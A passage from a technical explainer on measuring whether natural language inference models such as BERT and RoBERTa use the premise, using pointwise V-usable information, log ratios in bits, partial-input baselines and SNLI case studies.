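The nearest published substitute is Gururangan and colleagues' division of SNLI into Easy and Hard examples. Ignatev and colleagues tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa on 276 Easy and 285 Hard hypotheses. It was considerably less accurate on the Hard ones, and they suggest that it may rely on cues in the hypothesis. But when they guessed the labels using BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share, the guesses were better on the Hard examples than on the Easy ones. So the two groups evidently differ in how the premise relates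 to the hypothesis as well as in how much the hypothesis reveals about the label. A model would be accurate on Easy examples whether it read the premise or ignored it. Only confidence could distinguish the two cases, and that is where the plots are hardest to read.

When both models are nearly certain, their points cluster in the top right corner. Suppose the context raises confidence from 0.95 to 0.999. The probability left for wrong labels falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000, but the point is only 0.049 above the diagonal. A rise from 0.50 to 0.549 would put the point the same distance above the diagonal, although it leaves the model almost as unsure as before. Measuring the shift on a logarithmic scale, in bits, distinguishes the two cases.

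## Expressing the shift in bits

In information theory, the surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Surprisal is 1 bit if the model's confidence in the correct label is 1/2, 2 bits if it is 1/4, and 0 if it is 1. Guessing evenly among three labels gives a surprisal of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, per example. The average surprisal of the correct labels over a test set is the log loss in bits. Most software computes log loss with natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits.

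### Information that a given kind of model can use

The standard measure of what one variable reveals about another is Shannon's mutual information, which assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with this assumption using intercepted messages. Encrypted messages have as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, even though they are useless to anyone who can't break the cipher.

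Xu and colleagues therefore limit the observer to a predictive family V, a set of functions that turn an input into probabilities. When an experimenter fine-tunes RoBERTa, V is everything RoBERTa could compute with any values of its parameters. The predictive V-entropy of the label Y is the lowest average cost that any function in the family can achieve without an input:

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)].

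Here f[∅](Y) is the probability that the function f gives the correct label when its input is empty, E is the average over all examples the task could produce, and inf is the lowest value attainable by any f in V. With a real input X, the lowest cost is the conditional V-entropy:

H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)].

V-information, also known as usable information, is the saving that the input makes possible:

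I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, processing an input can increase its usable information, as decryption does, although it can never increase mutual information.

The family must satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a function in the family can produce certain probabilities, the family must also contain a function that produces those probabilities for every input. This ensures that V-information is never negative, since a model can always ignore an unhelpful input. Fully fine-tuned networks meet the condition because they can set the relevant weights to zero. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that a network may not meet it if its first layer is frozen and mixes two inputs.

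No one can find the best function in such a family exactly, so researchers estimate V-information from trained models. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tune one model, g′, on the real inputs and another, g, on empty strings with the same labels. They then define the pointwise V-information (PVI) of a test example with input x and correct label y:

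PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y).

The average PVI over the test set estimates the V-information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative PVI for a single example means the model would have done better to ignore the input. A later variant, from *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023), replaces the two fine-tuned models with two prompts.

### Why the comparison needs only two models

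Let p_full, p_partial and p_none be the confidences of a full-input model, a partial-input model and a model trained on empty strings. Then

PVI(context and target → y) = log₂ p_full − log₂ p_none

PVI(target → y) = log₂ p_partial − log₂ p_none.

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels p_none and leaves

log₂ p_full − log₂ p_partial = log₂(p_full / p_partial).

The experimenter therefore doesn't have to train the third model. A log ratio of 1 bit means confidence is twice as high with the context as without it, and −1 bit means half as high. The average log ratio is the partial-input model's test log loss minus the full-input model's, in bits.

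This average estimates a quantity that Hewitt and colleagues call conditional V-information:

I_V(context → Y | target) = H_V(Y | target) − H_V(Y | target and context).

Hewitt and colleagues introduced the measure for probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's internal activations. Probing studies often compared the activations' score with that of a simple baseline, such as the identity of the word. This comparison penalises activations that contain only information the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the baseline to both classifiers and the activations to only one. The partial-input comparison has the same design, with the target as the baseline.

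The log ratio is more reliable as an average over a dataset than for a single example. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn against comparing different parts of the input within one example, because each model is fitted to the whole dataset. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes little kids running around a pole and the hypothesis is that they are fighting outside. Shuffling the words raises BERT's PVI for this pair, although it lowers the average for the dataset. The increase does not show that word order hides the answer in this pair.

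### Why one confident error weighs so much

Take four test examples:

| Partial-input confidence | Full-input confidence | Confidence shift | Log ratio in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.00 |
| Average | | 0.08 | 0.06 |

In the last example, the full-input model is fairly sure of a wrong label, and the probability of the correct label falls from 0.80 to 0.20. This loss of 0.60 is only slightly larger than the gain of 0.55 in the third example, where the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.85. In bits, the loss is 2 and the gain is about 1.5, because the probability halves twice in the last example but less than doubles twice in the third. The 2-bit loss nearly cancels the gains from the other three examples combined.

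Using logarithms amounts to scoring the test set as a single long prediction. The full-input model gives the four correct labels a joint probability of 0.92 × 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.20, or 0.153, compared with 0.128 for the partial-input model. Although the full-input model gives three of the labels a higher probability, its joint probability is only 1.2 times as high.

Losses in bits can also be arbitrarily large, while gains are limited by the confidence without the context. If that confidence is 0.80, the context can add at most 0.32 bits, by raising it to 1. If the full-input confidence in the last example were 0.01 instead of 0.20, the log ratio would be −6.3 bits. The average log ratio would then be about −1 bit, suggesting that the context hurt, even though the average confidence shift would still be slightly positive, at 0.035.

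The heavy penalty is appropriate if the model has made a mistake, but sometimes the label is wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues list the ten SNLI test examples with the lowest PVI for BERT. In one, the premise describes an Asian woman laughing, the hypothesis is "The woman is not laughing", and the official label is entailment, so BERT is penalised for giving a wrong label a low probability. In another, BERT fails to infer that women enjoying table tennis are playing ping pong. It gives the official label a probability of about 0.001 in both cases, and the PVIs are similar (−7.9 and −8.7 bits).

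An experimenter should therefore report the average confidence shift alongside the average log ratio and read the examples with the most negative ratios. Temperature scaling helps with overconfidence in general, but it cannot correct a wrong label.

### What the premise adds on SNLI

Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on several versions of SNLI, each of which kept only part of the information in the input. They published the average PVI for each label, in bits. The last column here is the mean of the three:

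| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.19 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.11 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.57 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.00 |
| Only the words that both share | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.30 |

Subtracting the hypothesis-only row from the first row shows that the premise adds about 0.62 bits for entailment, 0.51 for neutral and 0.72 for contradiction. These are average log ratios for each label, not V-information, which is zero within a label because a model trained on only one label would have nothing to predict. But the three labels are almost equally common, so averaging across them gives a fair estimate for the whole dataset. Both sentences together provide about 1.19 bits, of which the hypothesis alone provides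 0.57 and the premise adds 0.62.

These figures are easier to picture as probabilities. Without any input, a model can do no better than about 1/3 confidence. Adding the hypothesis raises the typical confidence (the geometric mean) to about 0.49, and adding the premise raises it to 0.76.

On its own, however, the premise provides almost no information, as expected from SNLI's balanced design. A model can therefore gain the 0.62 bits only by relating the premise to the hypothesis. Subtracting the hypothesis's information from the premise's would give −0.57 bits, as if the premise made predictions worse.

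The shuffled row limits what one can infer about how BERT relates the premise and hypothesis. Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, so the model could still tell which words came from the premise. With the words shuffled, it lost only 0.06 to 0.09 bits per label, and still outperformed the model that saw only the hypothesis in its normal order by an average of 0.54 bits.

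O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, propose a way to put such losses in proportion. Their "ablated information" is the share of the context's added information that disappears when one damages the context and retrains the model:

(I_V(full input) − I_V(input with damaged context)) / (I_V(full input) − I_V(target)).

For the shuffled SNLI sentences, this comes to roughly 12%, although some of the loss may come from shuffling the hypothesis, which O'Connor and Andreas would have left intact. Their experiments used small language models that predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. Shuffling all the words in a distant block of context removed 41% of the information the block added about the next 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Shuffling them only within groups of three removed 14%.

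Most of the premise's contribution on SNLI could therefore come from words in the hypothesis that match, generalise or conflict with words in the premise. BERT may also be able to restore the order of some shuffled sentences, since there are few sensible ways to arrange "kiss two . girls". The 0.62 bits are good evidence that the premise matters, but only weak evidence that BERT follows its grammar.

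The result also depends on the family of models. Unlike the bag-of-words classifier in *Reading Why*, BERT can match words across the two sentences even when the words are shuffled, so the same premises contain much more usable information for BERT.

### Unit tests for datasets

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, turn these quantities into unit tests, by analogy with the small automatic checks that programmers run on software. Each test asks whether some amount of usable information is above or below a tolerance, which they set at 0.01 bits. There are five quantities, and each has a test for being above the tolerance and one for being below it. With the hypothesis as the feature under suspicion, the BERT results for SNLI give:

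| Source of information | Name of the test if above 0.01 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input | viability | 1.19 |
| Hypothesis | applicability | 0.57 |
| Premise | non-exclusivity | 0.00 |
| Whole input, beyond the hypothesis | insufficiency | 0.62 |
| Whole input, beyond the premise | necessity | 1.19 |

The insufficiency test is the same as the partial-input comparison. It passes on SNLI, so the hypothesis alone is not sufficient. But the non-exclusivity test fails because the premise alone is uninformative, so Zhang and colleagues would call the hypothesis an "exclusive" feature. They state that every exclusive feature is also sufficient. SNLI is a counterexample, because the rest of the information lies in the relation between the two sentences. A tester who checked only whether the premise was informative by itself would wrongly conclude that the task doesn't need it.

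Zhang and colleagues measured how much information SNLI models get from the words that the premise and hypothesis share. With T5-base, a different pretrained network, these words provide 0.289 of the 0.969 bits in the full input. They class this overlap as an artifact. Unlike the artifacts in the hypothesis, it can be exploited only by looking at the premise, so a large log ratio may come partly from a shortcut.

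The same method works on newer kinds of data, such as the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains pairs of Reddit comments. The task is to predict which comment readers preferred. T5-base extracts 0.117 bits from the full text and 0.066 bits from the difference in length alone. Once the length difference is known, the text adds another 0.069 bits, so length is an artifact but doesn't account for all the usable information. The last two figures total 0.135 bits, which is 0.018 more than the full text gives. Stating the length difference explicitly may make it easier for the model to use, or the gap may be estimation error. If so, the error exceeds the tolerance of 0.01 bits. It would be safer to base the tolerance on the variation between repeated training runs.

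### Overfitting, random seeds and small datasets

Overfitting shows up in bits before it shows up in accuracy, because bits depend heavily on confident errors. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained BERT and three other networks on SNLI for ten epochs. Their test-set V-information estimates were similar across the networks for the first three epochs, then spread apart and fell. By the tenth epoch the estimates were at their lowest, although accuracy was only slightly below its peak. This is another reason to stop training at the lowest validation log loss.

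Overfitting can also affect the full-input model more than the partial-input model, since it has more material to memorise. O'Connor and Andreas found an extreme case, in which models that received only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of a distant context predicted later text better than models that received all of it. Deleting words can't add information, and the result held across several training runs. They suspect that the shorter context gave the model less to overfit. In a partial-input comparison, the same effect would make the context look less useful than it is.

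PVI is fairly stable across random seeds. Between four BERT runs on SNLI, the correlation of PVI over the test examples was 0.88 to 0.90, so the runs largely agree on which examples are easy or hard for BERT. The log ratio is probably less stable, because subtracting one model's result from another's removes much of the difficulty they share and keeps the noise from both. Stability also falls when the input provides little information. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the correlation between different networks was only 0.40 to 0.65, compared with more than 0.80 on SNLI. If the context adds little, most of the variation in log ratios between examples may be noise.

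Small datasets cause two problems. The first is statistical error, for which Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound. With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from n examples is off by no more than

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / n),

where R measures how easily the family can fit random noise and B is the largest size that a log-probability can take. The error shrinks with the square root of n and grows as confidences become more extreme. The bound is too loose to serve as an error bar. With 10,000 examples and confidences as low as 0.001, the second term alone is about 0.5 bits at the 95% level, nearly as large as the premise's whole contribution on SNLI. Resampling the test set gives a more useful interval.

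The second problem is that the training set may be too small for a model to learn the task. A model can learn the link between "sleeping" and contradiction from relatively few examples, but probably needs more to learn how to compare two sentences. The log ratio would then understate what the context could add. Ethayarajh and colleagues check for this by training on growing fractions of the data. On SNLI, 80% of the training set gives the same estimate as all of it, so more data would probably change little. Checking a partial-input comparison this way requires training both models on each fraction and seeing whether the gap between them levels off.

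### Little room at the top

The context cannot add much when the target has already made the model confident. Mualem, Pastor-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting*, measured this ceiling effect on LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in hidden words in any order. They hid words in 100 texts, recorded the model's probability for each correct word, revealed some of the other words and measured again. The average gain depended strongly on the starting point:

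| Probability before | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 0.05–0.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.10–0.20 | 0.51 |
| 0.20–0.30 | 0.49 |
| above 0.90 | 0.01 |

This experiment used a single model with fixed parameters that predicted over a whole vocabulary, so the sizes of the gains won't carry over to classifiers with three labels. The upper limit on gains still applies to those classifiers, because a probability above 0.90 cannot rise by more than 0.10.

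Changing to bits does not remove the ceiling. The earlier rise from 0.95 to 0.999 is 0.07 bits and the rise from 0.50 to 0.549 is 0.13 bits, although the first removes nearly all the remaining doubt. The change in log-odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)), reflects this, at 5.7 for the first rise and 0.3 for the second. But its average does not measure usable information, and it is extremely sensitive to small errors in probabilities near 1.

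Keeping the log ratio and grouping the test examples by partial-input confidence is therefore better. In the earlier example of the runners on an airplane, the partial-input confidence is 0.85, so the log ratio can rise to at most 0.23 bits. An average of 0.1 bits would be substantial among examples that start at 0.85 but negligible among those that start at 0.30.

Comparisons between datasets need a similar correction. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) divides the gain over a baseline by the headroom, the largest gain that the full input allows. Garg tested this on networks trained to pool the results of several scientific studies, measuring the share of variance explained instead of bits. On a new kind of data, the network still recovered 95% of the headroom, although its gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, because the headroom itself had fallen from 0.62 to 0.33.

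On SNLI, the hypothesis leaves about 1.01 bits of uncertainty about the label, and the premise removes 0.62 of them, or 61%. The exact headroom is unknown, but the premise probably removes more than 61% of it, because no model can remove the uncertainty that comes from annotators disagreeing about the label.

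## What a positive, zero or negative shift proves

A full-input model with a lower log loss than the partial-input model seems to be using the context. The argument for this is valid, but one of its premises is hard to check.

### The lowest loss possible without the context

A full-input model ignores its context if, for any given target, it outputs the same probabilities with every context. Take a hypothesis that appears with many premises, and suppose the correct label is contradiction in 70% of those pairs, neutral in 20% and entailment in 10%. If a model that ignores the premise gives the three labels probabilities r₁, r₂ and r₃, its expected log loss on these pairs is

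0.7 log₂(1/r₁) + 0.2 log₂(1/r₂) + 0.1 log₂(1/r₃).

If three outcomes occur with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, predicting those same probabilities gives an average loss of 1.16 bits. The more confident prediction of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 gives 1.40 bits, and equal probabilities give 1.58. Gibbs' inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows that no prediction has a lower average loss than the true frequencies.

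The same holds for every other hypothesis. Averaging over all targets gives H(Y | target), the entropy of the label given the target. No model that ignores the context can have an expected log loss below this entropy, so a full-input model with a lower expected loss must depend on the context.

This argument is about expected loss, but a model can have a lower loss on a small test set by luck. The experimenter therefore needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two losses on held-out examples.

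A similar argument works for accuracy, because a model that ignores the context can't be right more often than one that always picks the most common label for each target. The argument fails for average confidence. In the example above, a model whose probabilities match the true frequencies has an average confidence of 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 in the correct label, while the overconfident model has 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645. A full-input model could therefore show a positive average confidence shift of about 0.1 without using the premise. Its average confidence would prove that it uses the premise only if it exceeded the accuracy of the best target-only classifier, here 0.70. Temperature scaling reduces this problem, and measuring the shift in bits removes it.

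### The partial-input model's own shortfall

The argument compares the full-input model with the best possible target-only predictor. The experimenter has only a trained partial-input model, which may be worse. Each trained model's expected loss is the lowest possible loss for its input plus a shortfall:

partial-input loss = H(Y | target) + partial-input shortfall

full-input loss = H(Y | target and context) + full-input shortfall.

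The expected log ratio is the partial-input model's loss minus the full-input model's loss. It therefore equals the information the context adds, plus the partial-input shortfall, minus the full-input shortfall. Even if the full-input model ignored the context, the expected log ratio could be positive by as much as the partial-input shortfall. A positive result proves that the full-input model uses the context only if it is larger than that shortfall, which nobody can observe directly.

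*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) makes the same point in general terms. A model's expected log loss is an upper bound on an entropy, so the difference between two losses is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information. The paper's main theorem limits how much information any method can guarantee from a sample. That limit is not an obstacle here, because with 10,000 examples it is about 34 bits, and three labels can carry at most 1.58 bits.

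In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) call comparisons between separately trained models "rather indirect evidence" because the differences are often small and can come from the tuning, the random seeds or the number of models tried.

A suboptimal hypothesis-only model is very unlikely to explain the whole gap on SNLI. BERT's log loss is about 1.01 bits from the hypothesis alone and 0.39 bits with the premise. If full-input BERT ignored the premise, some hypothesis-only predictor would also have to reach 0.39 bits. Yet even T5-XXL was less than a point more accurate than BERT on hypotheses alone. Ignoring the premise doesn't change a model's architecture, so for RoBERTa, the relevant limit is the best hypothesis-only RoBERTa, not the best conceivable predictor. A slightly undertrained partial-input model could easily explain a gap as small as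 0.02 bits or one point of accuracy.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing data for which the lowest target-only loss is known. If every target appears equally often with each of three labels, that loss is exactly log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Any full-input model with a clearly lower expected loss must use the context, so the experimenter doesn't need to train a partial-input model. Some datasets of questions about images, such as VQA 2.0, approximate this design. In other datasets, the experimenter could look for targets that recur many times with different contexts and count their labels. Such targets would mostly be short and generic, so the result might not hold for the rest.

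### How a good average can hide neglect

Even a conclusive result shows only that the model uses the context on some examples. In an invented test set, the target reveals the label on 55% of examples. Both models answer these correctly, the full-input model without using the context. On the other 45%, the target reveals nothing about the label, so the partial-input model guesses, while the full-input model uses the context and is right 80% of the time.

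| Share of examples | Partial-input accuracy | Full-input accuracy | Does the full-input model read the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.00 | 1.00 | no |
| 45% | 0.33 | 0.80 | yes |
| All | 0.70 | 0.91 | on 45% |

The overall accuracies are the ones Srikanth and Rudinger published for SNLI. This illustration shows that a model could have both accuracies while ignoring the premise on most examples, but it is not a finding about RoBERTa.

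Measuring confidence does not help. Suppose both models are certain of their answers on the 55%, and that on the rest the full-input model gives 0.8 to its chosen label and 0.1 to each of the others. The average log ratio is then zero on the 55%, 0.66 bits on the 45% and 0.30 bits overall. But a model that read every context would also be certain on the 55%, so its log ratios there would be zero too. It would have the same confidences as the full-input model on every example in the test set, so no statistic based on those confidences could distinguish them. The two would differ only if someone changed a context so that the label predictable from the target alone was no longer correct.

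The real SNLI is less cleanly divided than the invented data. The best hypothesis-only log loss on the invented data is 0.45 × 1.58, or 0.71 bits, whereas BERT's on SNLI is about 1.01 bits. Real hypotheses evidently give weaker clues on a larger share of examples. A model could therefore neglect the premise only partly, using it but giving it too little weight when the hypothesis contains a strong cue.

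Srikanth and Rudinger propose that if a model becomes more confident when given the context, we may conclude that it "utilizes both C and T during inference as intended", where C is the context and T is the target. The invented model meets this condition on average, but the conclusion is false for most of its predictions. The words "as intended" are also a problem, because a model can depend on both parts without reasoning about them.

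### Combining the two parts without reasoning

A model might add up evidence from the context and the target separately, without relating the two. Hessel and Lee developed a test for this in models that classify posts from their text and image. They run the trained model on every text paired with every image. They then replace each pair's score with the text's average score plus the image's average score, minus the overall average. This keeps what the text and image each contribute on their own and removes what depends on their combination.

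If a task requires combining the inputs, accuracy should fall sharply when the combinations are removed. On artificial data built to require them, one model fell from 99.6% to 49.4%, about chance level. LXMERT, a network fine-tuned to answer questions about images, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0. But on seven tasks with ordinary social media posts, such as judging an author's intent or predicting a post's popularity, removing the combinations often made little or no difference, even for some complex models that had outperformed simpler ones. Beating both single-input baselines therefore does not show that a model relates its inputs.

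On SNLI, the premise is almost uninformative by itself, so the separate evidence it provides probably explains little of the gain. The bag-of-words classifier described earlier, which adds up evidence from individual words, gained less than a point from the premise. Most of the gain must come from relating the two sentences, though that can be as mechanical as looking up an entry in a table.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* constructs such a case by putting one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. The premise word is A, C or E and the hypothesis word is B, D or F. Together they determine the label:

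| Premise word | Hypothesis word B | Hypothesis word D | Hypothesis word F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. For example, when the hypothesis word is B, the label is entailment if the premise word is A, contradiction if it is C and neutral if it is E. If the nine combinations are equally common, all three labels are equally likely to someone who sees only the hypothesis word or only the premise word. Someone who sees both words knows the label for certain.

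In the most extreme version, the dataset contains only these nine combinations. A well-trained partial-input model has a confidence of 1/3 on every example, and a full-input model can reach 1, which gives a confidence shift of 0.67 and a log ratio of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This is the most information that a context can add with three equally common labels, and more than twice what the premise adds for BERT on SNLI. Hessel and Lee's test would also detect a strong dependence on the combination. Yet the model has only memorised a table with nine entries, and the data contains no meaning to reason about.

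A less artificial experiment in the same paper used real SNLI sentences. BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when only the last noun of the premise was added. The paper describes this as solving 15% of the "hard" examples, those BERT got wrong from the hypothesis alone. That figure is the 4.5-point gain divided by the 29.9% of examples that were hard. If adding the noun also made some correct answers wrong, the model must have solved more than 15% of the hard examples.

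In one test example, the premise is "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". Hypothesis-only BERT chose entailment. BERT given the extra word "camera" correctly chose contradiction, although it never saw the word "smiling". To find out why, the researchers looked up the training examples that the network represented most similarly to this one. With "camera" added, these included premises in which a child smiles at a camera, paired with hypotheses in which a child is crying. Without it, they were pairs such as "Young boy crying in a stroller" and "A boy is crying", which are labelled entailment.

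The paper calls the noun an artifact because it appears useless to a human reader, which may be slightly too strong. People tend to smile for cameras, so "camera" is some evidence against crying, and in another of the paper's examples the noun "train" helps BERT infer that a boy is playing with toys. Still, a noun alone doesn't justify the label, and most readers would want the rest of the premise before deciding.

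The noun alone recovers about a quarter of the accuracy that the whole premise adds. This doesn't show that full-input BERT relies on the noun, since the full input also includes "smiling", which is a much better clue. But the confidence shift would be positive whether or not it does.

### Shifts near zero

If the confidence shift on an example is close to zero, the context may be redundant or the model may be neglecting it. The hypothesis "Experts were sentient", for example, needs no premise, so even a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from one. If the partial-input confidence is already near 1, either explanation is possible. If it is near 1/3, a context that settles the label should raise the model's confidence, so a zero shift suggests the model is neglecting the context, unless the label is too debatable for any context to settle.

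A recent example is Ebika (2026), in *CamSpokenNLI*, which introduces small NLI datasets in Cameroon Pidgin English and Camfranglais, a mixture of French, English, Pidgin and local languages. Each has 114 pairs, written and labelled by one native speaker. Ebika fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual network, using the same kind of five-part rotation as Brown and colleagues. In two further settings, the model trained on one language and was tested on the other:

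| Training and test language | Full input | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| Pidgin | 44.7% | 41.8% |
| Camfranglais | 46.2% | 47.1% |
| Pidgin, then Camfranglais | 40.1% | 44.2% |
| Camfranglais, then Pidgin | 45.6% | 48.8% |

In 12 comparisons, with three random seeds per setting, the full-input model did better in six and worse in six. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The premises contain relevant information. In one pair, the premise is that Dad is at home waiting, and the false hypothesis is that he is at work. A speaker of Pidgin would need the premise to judge pairs like this. But each model trained on only about 91 examples, in a language variety that its original training probably covered poorly. With so little training, little of the information was usable, in the previous section's sense, for this network.

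Ebika also warns that "not significantly different" does not mean equivalent. McNemar's test, used here, counts only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 40 such items among the 114, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if one model gets at least 27 of the 40 right, a gap of 12 percentage points. The premise could well be adding five points without the test detecting it.

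To show that a context adds nothing important, an experimenter has to choose a tolerance and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. Zhang and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.01 bits because estimates can fall slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero. Getting a confidence interval that narrow requires a lot of data. If log ratios vary between examples with a standard deviation of 1 bit, a test set of 10,000 examples gives a 95% margin of about 0.02 bits, twice the tolerance. Even an interval within the tolerance would show only that the average is near zero, which can also happen when gains on some examples cancel losses on others.

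### Negative shifts

A negative shift on a single example may be harmless. A fall in confidence from 0.98 to 0.90, for instance, leaves the prediction correct and could easily be noise. The most obvious cause of a large fall is a wrong label.

Ethayarajh and colleagues list the ten SNLI test examples that were hardest for BERT. In one of them, the premise is about two skateboarders racing and the hypothesis is "Two snowboarders race". The official label is entailment, which is probably a mistake, and BERT gave it a probability of about 0.001. A hypothesis-only model would probably have given it a much higher probability, because nothing in the hypothesis alone rules out entailment. The sharp fall in confidence is a sign that the full-input model has detected the conflict between the two sentences. Negative shifts on mislabelled examples are therefore evidence that the model uses the context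 well.

The published values for these ten examples are PVIs, not log ratios between full-input and partial-input models. The difference matters for "The woman is not laughing", the hypothesis wrongly labelled entailment, which has a PVI of −7.9 bits. The word "not" often accompanies contradiction in SNLI, so a hypothesis-only model would also give the official label a low probability. If that probability were 0.05, the log ratio would be only −5.2 bits, because the premise would account for just part of the drop in the label's probability.

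The context can also mislead a model when the label is correct. The hardest example on the list has the premise "Twenty five people are marching" and the hypothesis "A man plays the trombone on the sidewalk". The official label is neutral, which is reasonable because there could be a trombonist in or near a march. BERT gave that label a probability of about 0.0003. This may be because BERT has learned to treat two different activities as a contradiction, since they often are in SNLI. If so, the model relies heavily on the premise but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

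Sorting the examples by log ratio does not separate these causes, so someone has to read the most negative ones. The individual annotators' judgments can help. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that examples that annotators disagreed on were generally harder for BERT, so a strongly negative shift is more reason to suspect the model when the annotators were unanimous.

A negative average over a whole test set needs a different explanation. The best full-input predictor can't have a higher expected loss than the best partial-input predictor, since it could ignore the context. By the equation for the two shortfalls, the expected log ratio is negative only if the full-input shortfall exceeds the partial-input shortfall by more than the information the context adds. This can happen if the model overfits, or if the test data differ from the training data so that a relation the model learned between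 context and label no longer holds. Neither cause implies that the model ignores the context, and in the second case the model does worse because it relies on the context.

### What ignoring the context costs in training

Whether a model learns to read its context depends partly on how much training rewards it for doing so. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for models that answer questions about images, including images they never received. The question is the target there and the image is the context, but the result applies to any pair of inputs.

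The proof uses Gibbs' inequality twice. Among models that ignore the context, the lowest expected log loss comes from reporting the true label frequencies for each target, and that loss is H(Y | target). Among all models, the lowest comes from reporting the true frequencies for each combination of target and context, and it is H(Y | target and context). The difference is

H(Y | target) − H(Y | target and context) = I(Y; context | target),

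which is the information the context adds once the target is known. Ignoring the context therefore costs exactly this much and no more. If the context adds 0.01 bits, a model that never looks at it can come within 0.01 bits of the lowest possible loss. More training data of the same kind would not increase the penalty.

The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the true frequencies. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training loss "cannot identify grounding", meaning dependence on the image. This is strictly true only when the image adds no predictive information. If it adds even a little, only a model that uses the image can reach the exact minimum. But real training stops near the minimum, and it can easily miss an improvement of 0.01 bits while reducing the loss in other ways.

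*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a similar failure in robots that learn to follow written instructions. If the instruction can always be inferred from the camera image, it adds no information about the right action. The robot's controller can then learn to act on the image alone, and it fails in new situations where the image doesn't reveal the instruction.

On SNLI the average penalty is substantial, roughly the 0.62 bits that the premise adds for BERT, but the same proof applies to each target separately, and the penalty varies widely between them. In Poliak and colleagues' counts, 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions. If this word were the only clue and the other two labels were equally likely, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.65 bits, so the premise could add at most that much. For "Nobody", which appeared only in contradictions,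 the premise could add nothing. With no clue in the hypothesis, it could add up to 1.58 bits. Training therefore rewards reading the premise least where the artifacts are strongest, as in the invented test set, where ignoring the context on 55% of examples carries no penalty.

A model may still use the context on those examples. Ahmed and colleagues point out that their result shows only that the loss cannot rule out neglect, not that training leads to it. They expect training to favour neglect in image models, because the language part starts out well trained and can predict most answers before the image part has learned much. That imbalance is largely absent in NLI, where the same pretrained network processes both sentences. A network that has learned to compare sentences on harder examples may also compare them on easy ones, since it would have to learn separately when the comparison is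 unnecessary.

One possible remedy is to change the training objective. Ahmed and colleagues analyse an extra loss term that rewards a model for distinguishing the true context from several false ones. A model that ignores the context scores all the candidates equally, so with five candidates its loss on this term is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. But they also show that the extra term makes no difference where the context adds no information about the label. If every training hypothesis containing "Nobody" is labelled a contradiction, a model doesn't need the premise to label those examples correctly, and a test set with the same pattern cannot show whether the model uses it. Testing this requires an example that breaks the pattern, such as the hypothesis "Nobody is outside" with a premise describing an empty street.

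## Editing the context so that the right answer changes

Suppose the target alone points to one label, and someone edits the context so that another label becomes correct. A model that ignores the context will keep giving its old answer, which is now wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger tested their full-input models this way in their second experiment. The same model answers before and after the edit, so the test avoids the problems of comparing two separately trained models.

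### The girl and the ox

In one SNLI example, the premise describes a little girl in a pink hat walking an ox in a green field. The hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", so the label is contradiction. Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the premise so that the girl sits on the ox while it carries her through the Sahara. They left the hypothesis alone, and the correct label became entailment. The new premise contains neither "riding" nor "desert", so a model can't find the answer just by matching identical words.

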